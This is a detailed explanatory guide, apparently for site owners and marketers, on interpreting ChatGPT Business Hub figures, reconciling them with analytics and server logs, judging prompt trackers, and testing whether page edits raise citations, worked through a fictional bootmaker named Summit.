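| 24 | 40 | 12 | 67% |
| 100 | 131 | 73 | 31% |
| 690 | 767 | 617 | 11% |

A 20% rise in mentions, from 690 to 828, would pass the test easily, with a result of about 3.5, but the same percentage rise in clicks, from 24 to 29, would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. To detect a rise of that size in clicks, Summit would need data from about nine 28-day periods before it and nine after. The 7-day view is even less reliable, because with an average of six clicks a week, anything from 2 to 11 is ordinary.

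### When the test is too confident

The test assumes that events are independent, and they often aren't. If 12 people each clicked twice, the 24 clicks reflect 12 decisions, and the range widens to about 12 to 42. Mentions have the same problem. If OpenAI counts answers and the typical conversation has three that mention Summit, 690 mentions come from 230 conversations, and a 20% rise barely passes, with a result of 2.0. At six mentions per conversation, the result is 1.4, which fails.

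Clicks can also arrive in bunches, for example after a television program about hillwalking. Weekly counts help reveal this. Counts of 5, 7, 6 and 6 fit the assumption well. Counts of 2, 3, 15 and 4 also total 24, but they suggest that something happened in the third week. The owner should find out what it was before comparing that month with another.

The click-through rate also depends on what OpenAI counts as a mention. Semrush says a name without a link doesn't count. If that's right, and ChatGPT named Summit another 1,000 times without a link, the rate for all appearances would be 1.4% instead of 3.5%. Summit can still compare its rate from month to month, as long as OpenAI doesn't change the rule.

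An owner who tests mentions, profile views and clicks every 28 days makes about 39 comparisons a year. About two of them will stand out by chance even if nothing changes.

### Changes that start outside the site

A change that passes the test is probably not due to chance, but it may not be due to the site either, because OpenAI can change which sources ChatGPT prefers. In 2025, ChatGPT's referrals to websites fell 52% in a month after OpenAI reportedly gave more weight to sources with direct answers, according to eMarketer's *How ChatGPT’s 52% referral traffic collapse could reshape SEO*.

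Even specialists have trouble explaining such falls. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of Reddit dropped steeply in August 2026, based on data from the tracking company Promptwatch. Promptwatch thought the obvious explanation was a shift in ChatGPT's choice of sources, but it couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection. Reddit's citations also fell over the same period by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode, so OpenAI may not have been the whole cause. Business Hub's counts come from OpenAI's own records, so publishers can be fairly sure that a drop in them is real, but the counts don't explain why it happened.

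More competition can have the same effect. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, has helped OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages for ChatGPT search, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot*. ChatGPT may now use some of those pages to answer questions it used to answer from Summit's.

The design of an answer affects clicks more than mentions. seoClarity, a search marketing software company, attributes the surge in referrals that began in May 2026 to clickable brand names within answers. WebFX, a marketing agency, describes a test in which OpenAI moved the button that shows an answer's sources into a "More actions" menu, where fewer people are likely to find the citations. If Summit's clicks fall by half while its mentions hold steady, a design change like this is a better first guess than a problem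 with its boots.

ChatGPT's growth can raise both counts. If OpenAI's user figures for July and November measure the same thing, use grew by at most 20% in a little over three months, or about 5% a month. Summit's counts could grow at that rate without any improvement. Winter, Christmas shopping or news of a rival's product recall could add much more.

The mentions chart can help narrow down the possible causes of a change. A jump on a single day suggests a new model, a new design or a news story, while a slow climb fits a season or a growing number of users. Search Console can help identify a seasonal effect, because cold weather should also raise Google impressions for "waterproof boots". Establishing whether a particular edit to the site worked requires a planned test.

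### Finding ChatGPT visits in analytics

Business Hub's clicks are easier to check than its mentions, because people who click should appear in the site's own records. Analytics software infers where they came from using the referrer and the campaign tag. The referrer is the address of the previous site, which browsers usually send when someone follows a link. The campaign tag, usually "utm_source=chatgpt.com", is text that ChatGPT adds to many links, and it stays in the page's address after the page opens.

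Google Analytics 4 (GA4), Google's free analytics software, sorts visits into channels such as Direct and Referral. It added an AI Assistant channel on 13 May 2026, but this can miss many ChatGPT visits. According to Clickport's *Why ChatGPT Traffic Shows as Direct in GA4 (2026)*, many ChatGPT links have a tag for the source but none for the medium (the type of traffic). Under Google's rules, visits from these links don't qualify for the new channel and can end up as Unassigned. Seer Interactive's *Your AI Traffic Is Hiding* instead lists visits from ChatGPT's citations under Referral. The owner can find the visits in any of these channels by filtering on the source.

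SearchPilot, which sells software for testing search changes, recommends grouping visits whose source contains "chatgpt.com" into a custom channel. It may be safer to include any source containing "chatgpt", because Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Updates To Improve Tracking In Analytics With More UTM Parameters* quotes a tag without the ".com". Terminus' *Tracking Referral Traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity* notes that custom channels also apply to past visits, so a site owner who sets one up today can still check last month.

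The owner then chooses the same 28 days in both tools. GA4 uses the time zone in the site's settings, but it is unclear which one Business Hub uses. If it uses California time, each day starts and ends eight hours late for a London shop. Over 28 days, that shifts about 1% of the period at each end, or less than one of Summit's 24 clicks. The difference matters much more for a single day, because some clicks could appear under different dates in the two tools.

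Sessions, GA4's term for visits, is the best figure to compare with clicks. The users figure is a poor match because it counts someone who visits three times in a month only once. A brand with several domains should also limit the GA4 figure to the domain its profile covers.

### Where the missing clicks go

The two totals will rarely agree, because a click can drop out at several points between ChatGPT and the analytics report.

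Some pages never load, for example because the user closes the tab after a second or loses phone signal. Business Hub has already counted the click, but the analytics code on the page never runs.

The page may also load without running the analytics code. Many European sites start analytics only after the visitor accepts cookies, and some visitors refuse or ignore the banner. Ad blockers and some privacy-focused browsers also stop the code. GA4 can estimate part of the missing traffic on busy sites, so the owner should check whether the report includes estimates.

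Other visits reach GA4 but appear under the wrong label. Conductor's *Your "Direct" Mobile Traffic Might Be From ChatGPT* explains that most phone apps, unlike web browsers, don't pass on a referrer. If someone taps an untagged link in the ChatGPT app, the site receives neither a referrer nor a tag, and GA4 records the visit as Direct, along with visits from people who typed the address.

UTM tags went missing from ChatGPT links on a large scale in October 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Removes UTM Parameters From ChatGPT Results*, noticed the change at about the time of the GPT-6 release. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem*, found sharp falls in ChatGPT traffic across several sets of analytics data, which analysts blamed on the untagged links. Dobler (2026), in *ChatGPT-Traffic*, describes a week-long fault, and Search Engine Journal cites an analyst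 who saw a fix begin on 15 October.

The fix may not have ended the problem. *ChatGPT外链不带来源信息了，做SEO的AI渠道归因该怎么做？*, from the Chinese technology column 数码评审团 (2026), says ChatGPT links stopped carrying source information on 9 October on computers and 29 October on phones. The column was still advising site owners about the change on 4 December. It cites an Indexly Research analysis of about 500 pages that used to get a good share of their visitors from ChatGPT. Visits labeled as coming from ChatGPT fell by about 31,000 a day while direct visits rose by about 26,000, and total traffic stayed roughly level. This is good evidence of a labeling problem, but the column's dates are secondhand and other accounts say the problem was much shorter.

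If a business opened its first Business Hub report on 10 November and the 28 days ended the day before, the period began on 13 October, when many links still lacked tags. A large gap between clicks and visits in that report may therefore have nothing to do with the site.

Business Hub's click total may include ad clicks, which can widen or hide the gap between that total and a site's own records. *Connect Your ChatGPT Business Hub With ChatGPT Ad Account* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Business Hub has a button labeled "Connect an ad account", so more businesses may now have both paid and unpaid clicks. An advertiser should give its ads their own campaign tag and exclude those visits when comparing site records with unpaid clicks.

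A site's analytics can also record far fewer visits from ads than the clicks OpenAI reports. In MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*, Nicholas Verity, chief executive of the marketing agency Cleverly, describes a single campaign for which OpenAI reported 57 clicks and Google Analytics recorded fewer than 20 visits, at most a third as many. Verity had added campaign tags, so missing tags are an unlikely explanation unless ChatGPT removed them. Accidental taps, pages that didn't load and blocked analytics are all possible explanations.

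Terminus advises treating the analytics figure as the minimum number of real visits. This is usually right, but tagged links can inflate the figure. If someone copies a link from ChatGPT and emails it to ten friends, the tag goes with it, and GA4 counts every friend who opens it as a visit from ChatGPT. Anyone who sees more visits than clicks should check for a shared link before suspecting that Business Hub undercounts clicks.

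### A worked example: 24 clicks and 17 visits

Suppose Business Hub shows 24 clicks for Summit and GA4 shows 17 visits from ChatGPT over the same 28 days. Summit ran no ads. The gap is seven clicks, or 29% of the Business Hub total.

Summit's web developer checks the server log, a file that records every request for a page. The log has 21 requests from ordinary browsers with a ChatGPT tag or referrer. Seventeen match the visits in GA4. Two came from people who went back to ChatGPT and clicked again within a few minutes, which GA4 treated as part of the same visit. The other two have no match in GA4, probably because the visitors refused cookies or used a blocker.

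| Explanation | Clicks | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits that GA4 credits to ChatGPT | 17 | 17 |
| Second clicks within the same visit | 2 | 19 |
| Requests in the server log that GA4 missed | 2 | 21 |
| No trace with a ChatGPT label | 3 | 24 |

The last three people may have arrived without a tag or referrer, or may never have reached the server. Summit can't tell which. It could look for a rise in direct visits, which would be easier to spot on a page that people rarely open directly. If the leather-care guide goes from two direct visits a month to 12, lost ChatGPT labels are a plausible cause. If the whole site gets 2,000 direct visits a month, chance alone can easily move that total by 90.

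Summit doesn't need to worry about a gap of this size. Its analytics captured 71% of only 24 clicks, so the underlying share could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. If GA4 records 14 of 24 next month, the underlying share may not have changed. If it records five, Summit should open a few ChatGPT links and check whether they still have their tags.

Summit can also use the gap to check other people's estimates. According to SearchPilot, the analytics company Loamly analyzed 446,000 visits and found that 70.6% of those from AI systems appear in GA4 as Direct. If that applied to Summit, only about seven of its 24 clicks would have had a ChatGPT label. Loamly must have inferred where the Direct visits came from, since they arrived without a label. A business with Business Hub can instead use OpenAI's click count to estimate how many of its own ChatGPT visits lose their label.

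Site owners have less control over tags than some advice implies. Terminus warns against inventing a tag, because ChatGPT creates the links. This is a better argument than 数码评审团's for adding tracking parameters to pages that ChatGPT might cite. If Summit put a ChatGPT tag on the public address of its leather-care guide, GA4 would count people who found that address on Google as visitors from ChatGPT. The product feed may be an exception because the retailer supplies those links, but the retailer would have to test whether ChatGPT keeps the tags.

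### What server logs add

Each line of a server log records the time, the page, the visitor's internet address and a user agent, which is the name a browser or program gives for itself. The log doesn't depend on cookies or code in the page, so it includes people analytics misses. If a service such as Cloudflare delivers stored copies of pages, the owner should use that service's logs, because many requests never reach the site's own server.

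The log also includes visits by OpenAI's software. OpenAI's crawler documentation lists four user agents, one each for ChatGPT search, training, users' requests and checking ads. Sites can give crawlers instructions in a file called robots.txt.

| User agent | Why it visits | Does robots.txt control it? | What a visit tells the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OAI-SearchBot | To find pages for ChatGPT search | Yes | ChatGPT search may be able to use the page |
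| GPTBot | To collect material that may help train models | Yes | OpenAI may use the page in training |
| ChatGPT-User | To open a page for a user's request | It may not | Someone's request led ChatGPT to the page |
| OAI-AdsBot | To check the landing page of an ad | The documentation doesn't say | Someone submitted the page as an ad |

None of these visits is a click. A person who follows a link from ChatGPT appears in the log with an ordinary browser's user agent and may also have a ChatGPT tag or referrer. OAI-SearchBot's user agent also contains the words "Chrome" and "Safari", so a crude filter could count it as a person.

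ChatGPT-User is the most interesting for publishers because it shows which pages ChatGPT opened in response to users, which partly makes up for the lack of page-level figures in Business Hub. If ChatGPT-User requests the leather-care guide 60 times in a month and only four people click through, ChatGPT is probably using the guide in answers that satisfy most users. But the number of requests can differ from the number of citations, because ChatGPT can open a page without using it, or cite a page already in its search index without opening it again. Requests may also come from custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users or companies set up for particular tasks.

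A site can't rely on robots.txt to stop these requests. In December 2025, OpenAI removed wording that had applied the file to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI's reasoning is that a user starts the visit. Blocking ChatGPT-User also wouldn't opt a site out of ChatGPT search, because OpenAI doesn't use it to decide which pages may appear there.

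The logs are most useful when mentions or clicks drop sharply. If OAI-SearchBot stopped visiting a week earlier, someone may have changed robots.txt or the firewall. Sites that block OAI-SearchBot don't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, although ChatGPT may still show them as navigational links. OpenAI says its systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt. But a lack of visits from OAI-SearchBot doesn't prove that the site is blocking it. If a site allows both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, OpenAI may crawl it once for both, so GPTBot's visits may also supply the search index.

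More crawling is weak evidence of more visibility. Cloudflare and OpenAI say that finding new pages can increase crawling at first, but Search Engine Journal notes that they gave no figures for how often ChatGPT cited those pages. Other programs can also easily identify themselves as GPTBot. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that each of its user agents uses, so a request from any other address is probably fake.

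### Following visits to sales and subscriptions

Business Hub doesn't track what happens after a click, so the business has to measure sales itself. In GA4, a shop can record each purchase as an event and apply the ChatGPT filter it used for visits. A publisher can do the same with newsletter sign-ups and paid subscriptions. It should also save the source in each subscriber's record, since a reader who pays for three years is worth more than one who cancels after the free trial.

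Small numbers are an even bigger problem here. If 2% of visitors buy something, Summit's 17 visits a month would produce about one sale every three months on average, and any given month would have a 71% chance of no sales. A month without sales would be compatible with a true purchase rate anywhere from zero to about 16%. Verity's ad campaign had no conversions, but fewer than 20 recorded visits are very weak evidence of whether ChatGPT users buy.

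Larger shops have this problem too. Kaiser and Schulze (2026) studied 12 months of data from 973 e-commerce websites with combined revenue of $20 billion. They found more than 50,000 transactions from ChatGPT referrals and 164 million from traditional channels. The average site, with revenue of about $21 million, made about one ChatGPT sale a week, or one for every 3,300 or so from the other channels. They submitted the paper in October 2025, so ChatGPT's share may well have grown since. The true share was probably higher even then, because referral data misses buyers who arrived without a label.

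Some vendors make much stronger claims. SearchPilot repeats an estimate that about 10% of AI visitors who arrive without a label make a purchase, compared with 2.5% of visitors on average. The 10% figure could easily be too high, because regular customers, who are more likely to buy, often go straight to a shop's website and can be mistaken for ChatGPT users.

Even good tracking misses some of the sales ChatGPT leads to. Someone may read about Summit's boots in ChatGPT on a phone, then search for "Summit boots" on a laptop that evening and buy a pair, and GA4 will credit Google. Asking "Where did you first hear about us?" at checkout can identify some of these buyers. They may misremember, but their answers don't depend on tags or cookies. For a plumber whose customers get the number from a ChatGPT profile and never open the website, asking callers may be the only practical way to count the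 jobs that came from ChatGPT.

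## Using the data to judge generative engine optimization

Business Hub can show that a business appeared more often after a GEO project, but its counts can't show whether the project caused the increase. Kaziukėnas thought that prompt trackers could, according to Rijo.

It makes sense to combine them because a tracker shows which questions lead to an appearance, while Business Hub counts appearances in front of real users. Suppose Summit, the bootmaker, rewrites its pages on waterproof boots. Over the next month, its tracker score for waterproof-boot prompts rises from 20% to 30%, its scores for other subjects barely move, and its Business Hub mentions rise by 15%. Together, these figures suggest that real users saw Summit mentioned more often and that questions about waterproof boots drove the increase.

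But both numbers could rise for reasons unrelated to Summit's pages. OpenAI might release a model that prefers manufacturers' sites for questions about waterproofing, or a rival might recall its best-selling boot. Even if rivals' scores stayed flat in the tracker, Summit can't separate the effect of its new pages from that of everything else it did that month. Seer Interactive (2026), a marketing agency, notes that ordinary search work has the same problem, because a company that fixes its page addresses, updates its descriptions and earns a few links in the same period can't tell which of them changed its traffic.

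Summit can get around this by changing some pages and leaving similar ones alone. For that it needs a tracker it can trust.

### Why prompt trackers disagree

Two trackers can both count appearances correctly and still give the same brand very different scores.

The first reason is the prompts, which vendors or their customers usually make up. Small differences in wording matter. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience research company SparkToro, complains in its *Office Hours* (2026) that trackers often ask for the "top five" of something, which real users hardly ever do. If ChatGPT tends to list Summit sixth, Summit will appear in most answers to "What are good walking boots?" and in almost none to "What are the top five walking boots?"

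Answers also vary from run to run. If ChatGPT recommends Summit in 30% of its answers to a question, a tracker that runs the question 20 times will usually report between 10% and 50%. Two trackers could easily report 20% and 40% on the same day.

Many trackers use OpenAI's API, which gives other companies' software access to its models, because it is easier to automate than the ChatGPT website. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by asking both the same 80 questions, 20 times each. For GPT-5.5, the API's sources included only 22.5% of the pages that the website cited. Adding up to five pages of Google results for each question raised this to 26.2%. The match was better for whole sites, at 48.7%, so an API tracker is more useful for checking whether ChatGPT cites Summit at all than for checking which page it cites.

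In two of the researchers' sessions on the website, ChatGPT switched to a different model without warning, after 14 and 16 successful runs. A tracker that didn't check which model was answering would have combined results from two models in one score.

Location and language can also affect the results. A tracker that asks a question from a data center in Virginia may get answers that list American shops, even though Summit's customers ask it from Leeds. Translating the prompts doesn't ensure that ChatGPT will look for sources in that language. When Jiang and colleagues asked questions in Chinese, GPT-5.5 searched only in English in about 70% of the runs.

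Customers have noticed that vendors' figures disagree. Mark Howard, chief operating officer of Time, told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that their "numbers are all different." He compared this to the early measurement of whether people could see online ads, when each company had its own system. Time instead relies mainly on visits from AI bots, which are real events on its own site, although a bot can fetch an article that no answer ever cites.

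Jacquelyn Cameron, chief revenue officer at Axios, was less troubled, because Axios ranks near the top whichever company does the measuring. Cameron and Howard could both be right. Trackers with different scores may still put the same few publishers far ahead, which is enough for a sales pitch but not for a bootmaker that wants to know whether it went from 12% to 16%.

### SparkToro's test of repeated answers

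Fishkin doubted that anyone could track AI recommendations, and tested the idea with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells AI tracking. They published the results in January 2026. About 600 volunteers copied the same 12 prompts into ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, and sent back the answers. The prompts asked for recommendations in categories such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports a total of 2,961 runs, with 60 to 100 for each prompt on each platform.

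ChatGPT and Google each had less than a 1 in 100 chance of listing the same brands twice, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of listing them in the same order. A client's screenshot of an answer that omits Summit is therefore weak evidence that Summit "doesn't appear in AI."

The percentage of answers that included each brand was much steadier. ChatGPT named the City of Hope hospital in 69 of 71 answers about cancer care, but put it first in only about a third of them. Fishkin concluded that the percentage of answers that include a brand is a reasonable measure, and that a brand's position in the list is random.

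The second conclusion goes too far. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) examined pairs of brands that appeared together in answers to the same question, and found that the same brand came first 78% to 81% of the time. Random order would give a figure not far above 50%. Many of those questions were about American internet providers, a market with a few big brands, so the order may well vary more for knives or novels. Position probably contains some information, but a tracker needs many runs to measure it.

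SparkToro also asked 142 people to write their own prompt for choosing headphones for a relative who travels. Almost no two prompts were alike, but when Gumshoe ran them all through several models, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. This surprised Fishkin, who had expected the differences in wording to ruin the measurement. The result is encouraging for Summit, because a panel of invented prompts may work if it captures what customers want, even if customers would word their prompts differently.

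Gumshoe has since worked out how many runs a tracker needs. Ten prompts, each in seven phrasings and sent to seven models, produce 490 answers and a margin of error of about five percentage points. Twenty rounds reduce the margin to one point. These are roughly the margins for 490 and 9,800 independent coin tosses, so they account for random variation in the answers but not for a poor choice of questions. If Summit's customers mostly ask about wide feet and the tracker's prompts are all about waterproofing, 9,800 answers will give a precise score that doesn't reflect most of their questions. An average of seven models may also differ from what ChatGPT's users see.

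Fishkin disclosed that Gumshoe sells trackers, and the two published their raw data. SparkToro also has an interest, since the night before the webinar it launched a feature that suggests prompts to track. But the main finding is easy to check, because anyone can ask ChatGPT ten times to recommend a microphone.

### Whether changing a page raises citations

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in 2023, in a paper on rewriting pages to make them more visible in AI answers. They gave the AI system a fixed set of sources that always included the rewritten page. On the open web, ChatGPT has to find the page first. Chen and Koudas also cite a recent benchmark in which most such methods were useless or harmful, while conventional search optimization still worked.

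Chen and Koudas's own study is the most informative on ordinary page changes. Over 90 days in the summer of 2026, they collected 158,099 answers from models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about American home internet and a small market for business software. Other studies had often compared pages on different sites, which is misleading because a famous site gets more citations and may also have tidier pages. When Chen and Koudas also compared pages on the same site, the usual advice no longer worked, as these figures from the home internet market show.

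| Feature of the page | Difference in citations across sites | Difference within the same site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data (labels that software can read) | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading, by one standard deviation | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The most-cited quarter of sites had question blocks on 43% of their pages, compared with 23% for the least-cited quarter, so the blocks seem to be a feature of successful sites rather than a cause of their success.

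The link between citations and how well a page matched people's questions did hold up. Among pages on the same site, those with a paragraph that matched one of the questions better by one standard deviation had 15.5% more citations. (A page one standard deviation above average matches better than roughly 84% of the others.) For ChatGPT alone, the figure was 9.5%. Pages with a better-matching title had 14.1% more citations overall, but the title made no difference for ChatGPT, which writes its own searches instead of using the question as typed.

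These are associations, since Chen and Koudas didn't edit any pages. But suppose the 9.5% is a causal effect, and Summit improves every page that ChatGPT cites by one standard deviation. If mentions rise in proportion to citations, a month with 690 mentions would instead have about 756. That is below the 767 needed to stand out from chance variation, so the effect of a thorough, successful project could go undetected in a single month's report.

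Whether ChatGPT cites a page depends mostly on whether it finds the page. When Chen and Koudas sent the questions again and recorded the searches, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Its own searches had returned every page it cited. How often and how high a page appeared in those searches explained 32% of the variation in citations within a site, while the page's features explained 2.8%. A good Google ranking helped little, because 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were not in Google's top 50 for the same searches.

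It therefore makes sense to look for technical faults before rewriting anything. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists several, including badly formed code and the AI system cutting off text before the useful part. Seer Interactive first checks whether a company once blocked AI bots and forgot about it.

Page edits have even less influence over which brands ChatGPT names. In 46% of cases where it named a brand that the question hadn't, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand, so the name apparently came from the model's training. Fishkin argues that AI systems usually write the list of brands first and look for supporting citations afterward, so getting onto a cited page won't necessarily get a business onto the list. That explanation fits large brands better than small ones. In the software market, where ChatGPT's model had little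 information about the vendors, the odds of an answer naming a vendor were about 40 times as high when a cited third-party page named it, compared with about four times as high for the internet providers. A small bootmaker probably has more to gain from an independent review than a well-known brand does.

### A test Summit could run

The test below asks whether a clearer answer near the top of a page leads ChatGPT to cite Summit more often.

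1. Choose 20 subjects that each have their own page, such as resoling, wide fittings and leather care. Avoid subjects so close that their pages compete for the same questions.
2. Write ten prompts for each subject, based on customers' emails and calls. Show the people who will edit the pages only five of them.
3. Run all 200 prompts once a day for 28 days, each in a new chat, from the same country and with the same model. Record whether each answer cites Summit's site.
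4. Rank the subjects by their scores, pair each with its neighbor, and toss a coin to decide which page in each pair to change.
5. Add a paragraph that answers the main question directly to those ten pages. Leave the other ten alone, and don't upload a product feed or start an ad campaign during the test.
6. Check the server log to see that OpenAI's search crawler has fetched the new versions, then run the same prompts for another 28 days.

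Each half of the test produces 2,800 answers before the change and 2,800 after it. Suppose these are the results.

| Pages | Answers citing Summit before | Answers citing Summit after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed | 336 (12%) | 560 (20%) | +8 points |
| Unchanged | 336 (12%) | 448 (16%) | +4 points |

The pages with new paragraphs gained eight points, but the unchanged pages gained four, so the best estimate of the paragraphs' effect is four points. A before-and-after comparison of the changed pages alone would give eight.

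To see how far luck could explain those four points, Summit should subtract the unchanged page's gain from the changed page's gain in each pair, because answers about the same subject tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the ten differences are 11, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2, 0, −1 and −3 points. They average 4, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 1.45, and with ten pairs the 95% range extends about 2.26 standard errors either side of the average. That range is 0.7 to 7.3 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

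One outlier can produce the same average. If one pair differed by 31 points and the other nine by an average of 1 point, the mean would still be 4, but the range would extend well below zero. Summit should then find out what happened with that subject before rewriting the rest of the site.

This test is also too small to reliably detect an effect like the one Chen and Koudas found. An increase of 9.5% would raise a score from 16% to about 17.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, Summit would need about 70 pairs, or fewer pairs with many more runs of each prompt. A shop with 20 suitable pages can detect a large effect, but a negative result wouldn't rule out a modest one.

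### What Business Hub adds to the test

The score for the whole panel rose by half, from 12% to 18%. If Business Hub mentions also rose by about half, from 690 to around 1,035, that would be some evidence that the panel resembles the questions people really ask.

Business Hub's data wouldn't show whether the new paragraphs worked, because it combines the changed and unchanged subjects. Without the edits, the panel's score would still have risen to 16% and mentions to about 920. Only 115 of the 345 extra mentions would come from the edits, and the report doesn't separate them from the other 230. If the 20 subjects accounted for only part of Summit's mentions, the edits' share would be even smaller.

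If the two disagree, the reason may be that fewer people asked about boots that month, or that the panel contains questions hardly anyone asks. OpenAI may also leave some of these citations out of its mention count, since the counting rule is uncertain.

Summit's own records are more useful here because Summit can divide them by page. Requests from ChatGPT-User, the software that opens pages when users ask for something, should rise more on the ten changed pages than on the other ten. Visits from ChatGPT should too, if there are enough to compare.

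A company with many separately claimed locations could use Business Hub to test whether optimization works. A chain of 40 American restaurants could randomly choose 20, improve their pages, and compare their mentions in Business Hub's reports with those of the other 20. The reports would reflect questions from real users, so the chain wouldn't need a tracker. Each restaurant would need enough activity to pass OpenAI's privacy thresholds.

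### Mistakes that would spoil the result

The tracker could inflate Business Hub's count. Summit's panel runs 5,600 prompts in 28 days. If it uses ChatGPT's website and OpenAI counts every citing answer as a mention, the panel adds 672 mentions before the change and 1,008 after it. Mentions from real users could stay at 690 while the reported total rose from 1,362 to 1,698, an increase of 25%. Using the API would probably avoid this, but the results would match what users see less closely. Summit could also finish the panel first and use a later period for the Business Hub comparison.

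Choosing which pages to edit by coin toss prevents the false gain that could appear if Summit edited the weakest ones. Suppose all 20 subjects have a true score of 12%. With 280 answers per subject, luck alone would put the lower ten at about 10.5% and the upper ten at about 13.5% in the first month. Both groups would tend to return to 12% the next month. If Summit had edited the lower ten, they would seem to have gained about three points on the others, even if the edits did nothing.

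Half the prompts stay hidden from editors, who might otherwise write for the panel instead of for customers. If the changed pages gain seven points on the prompts the editors saw and one point on the hidden ones, the average gain is four points, but the one-point gain is a better guide to what customers will notice.

Pages on the same site can also take citations from each other. Suppose ChatGPT starts to cite the new resoling page in answers where it used to cite the leather-care page. The changed pages gain two points, the unchanged ones lose two, and the test shows an effect of four points, although ChatGPT cites Summit no more often than before. If Summit's total citations in Business Hub stay flat, that would be a warning that its pages may only be taking citations from each other.

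Citations also drift over time. In Chen and Koudas's data, two-week periods two weeks apart shared about 40% of the variation in which of a site's pages ChatGPT cited, while periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. A spring score is therefore a poor baseline for an autumn test, and the test's result may not last until the following spring. Summit could repeat the test by making the same edits to the other ten pages later. If those pages then catch up, luck becomes a much less likely explanation.

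### Using discovery topics to choose what to write

Discovery topics come from conversations in which ChatGPT already cites the site, so they are better at showing what a site is known for than what it lacks. If "boot care" is Summit's top topic, writing a fifth page about it may add little. It is more useful to check whether each of Summit's existing boot care pages answers an actual question in a paragraph that makes sense on its own.

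The topics are too broad to show what those questions are. "Boot care" could mean drying wet boots, removing salt or replacing an insole. Customers' emails and support calls can narrow it down, and Seer Interactive recommends searching them for questions that nobody has answered yet. If many customers ask how to dry boots without cracking the leather, Summit has good reason to answer, whether or not ChatGPT cites the page.

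A missing topic is harder to interpret. If Summit sells mostly wide-fitting boots but never sees "wide feet" among its five topics, few people may be asking about them, or ChatGPT may be citing other sites when they do. Summit can ask ChatGPT ten questions about wide feet, several times each, and check which sources it cites. If rivals' fitting guides keep appearing, a proper guide of its own is worth writing.

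An unexpected topic can be the most valuable. If "boots recalled for loose soles" appears and Summit has never recalled anything, people may be confusing Summit with another company, and a short, clear statement on its website would help them. The example also shows that mentions can rise because of bad news.

### Where chasing mentions does harm

ChatGPT sends most sites only a small share of their visitors, so an edit that gains visitors from ChatGPT can easily lose more from other sources. Suppose Summit has 5,000 visits a month, 17 of them from ChatGPT. If repetitive question blocks make its pages tiresome and drive away 1% of the other visitors, it loses about 50 visits, roughly three times the total from ChatGPT.

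Readers can suffer in less visible ways. A health charity might write a paragraph about a medicine's usual dose and put the warning for people with kidney disease further down. If ChatGPT uses only that paragraph, a reader with kidney disease may never see the warning. Important exceptions should go in the same paragraph as the advice, even if that makes the paragraph longer and harder to quote.

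The value of third-party mentions has also created a market for them. Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* describes Stacker, a company that distributes brands' sponsored articles to thousands of publishers. Its annual recurring revenue grew from roughly $1 million in January 2024 to nearly $10 million. Its chief executive, Noah Greenberg, says that more mentions on other people's sites help a brand's AI visibility. This is plausible, but Stacker sells those mentions. If 50 sites carry the same sponsored article about Summit's boots and ChatGPT draws on several of them, a user may mistake one advertiser's opinion for a consensus. A publisher that runs such articles for money also risks losing the independence that made it worth citing.

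Businesses can also waste money on GEO. Publishers told Digiday that some GEO vendors promise "top citation" results without credible methods. No vendor controls which pages ChatGPT retrieves, but a vendor that chooses the test prompts can meet almost any guarantee. For example, Summit would probably come first for "Which bootmaker called Summit offers resoling?", but customers have no need to ask that. Before signing, a buyer should insist on choosing the prompts and on leaving half the pages unchanged for comparison.

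## How the reports compare with Google's and Microsoft's

Google and Microsoft tell site owners more about their AI answers than OpenAI does in Business Hub. Their reports show which pages appear, and Microsoft's also lists search queries and gives some idea of the competition. But Business Hub counts clicks, which Microsoft's AI report didn't do as of October 2026.

### What Glenn Gabe asked for

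Gabe, the search consultant who called for an "AI Search Console", described it in July 2025 in GSQI's *The Case for ASC*, on the website of his consultancy. AI search tools brought most sites less than 1% of their traffic at the time, but Gabe thought the growth was reason enough to give owners proper data. He asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and their competitors for 12 features. Business Hub provides at least part of four of them:

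- **Prompts that lead to an appearance, with follow-up questions marked.** Business Hub has five discovery topics instead.
- **Impressions in answers that quote or refer to a site's content.** Business Hub counts mentions, which may leave out citations.
- **Clicks and engagement.** Business Hub shows clicks but nothing about what visitors do next.
- **Trends over time.** Business Hub has a chart of mentions that covers 28 days at most.

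Gabe also wanted filters for prompts and landing pages, figures for each device and country, and an API for exporting the data in bulk. Four of the other five requested features would show site owners which pages an AI company had indexed, how often it crawled them, whether it had flagged any content as spam, and how users rated answers that drew on the site. The fifth would let owners temporarily remove a page from answers. Published descriptions of Business Hub mention none of these eight features.

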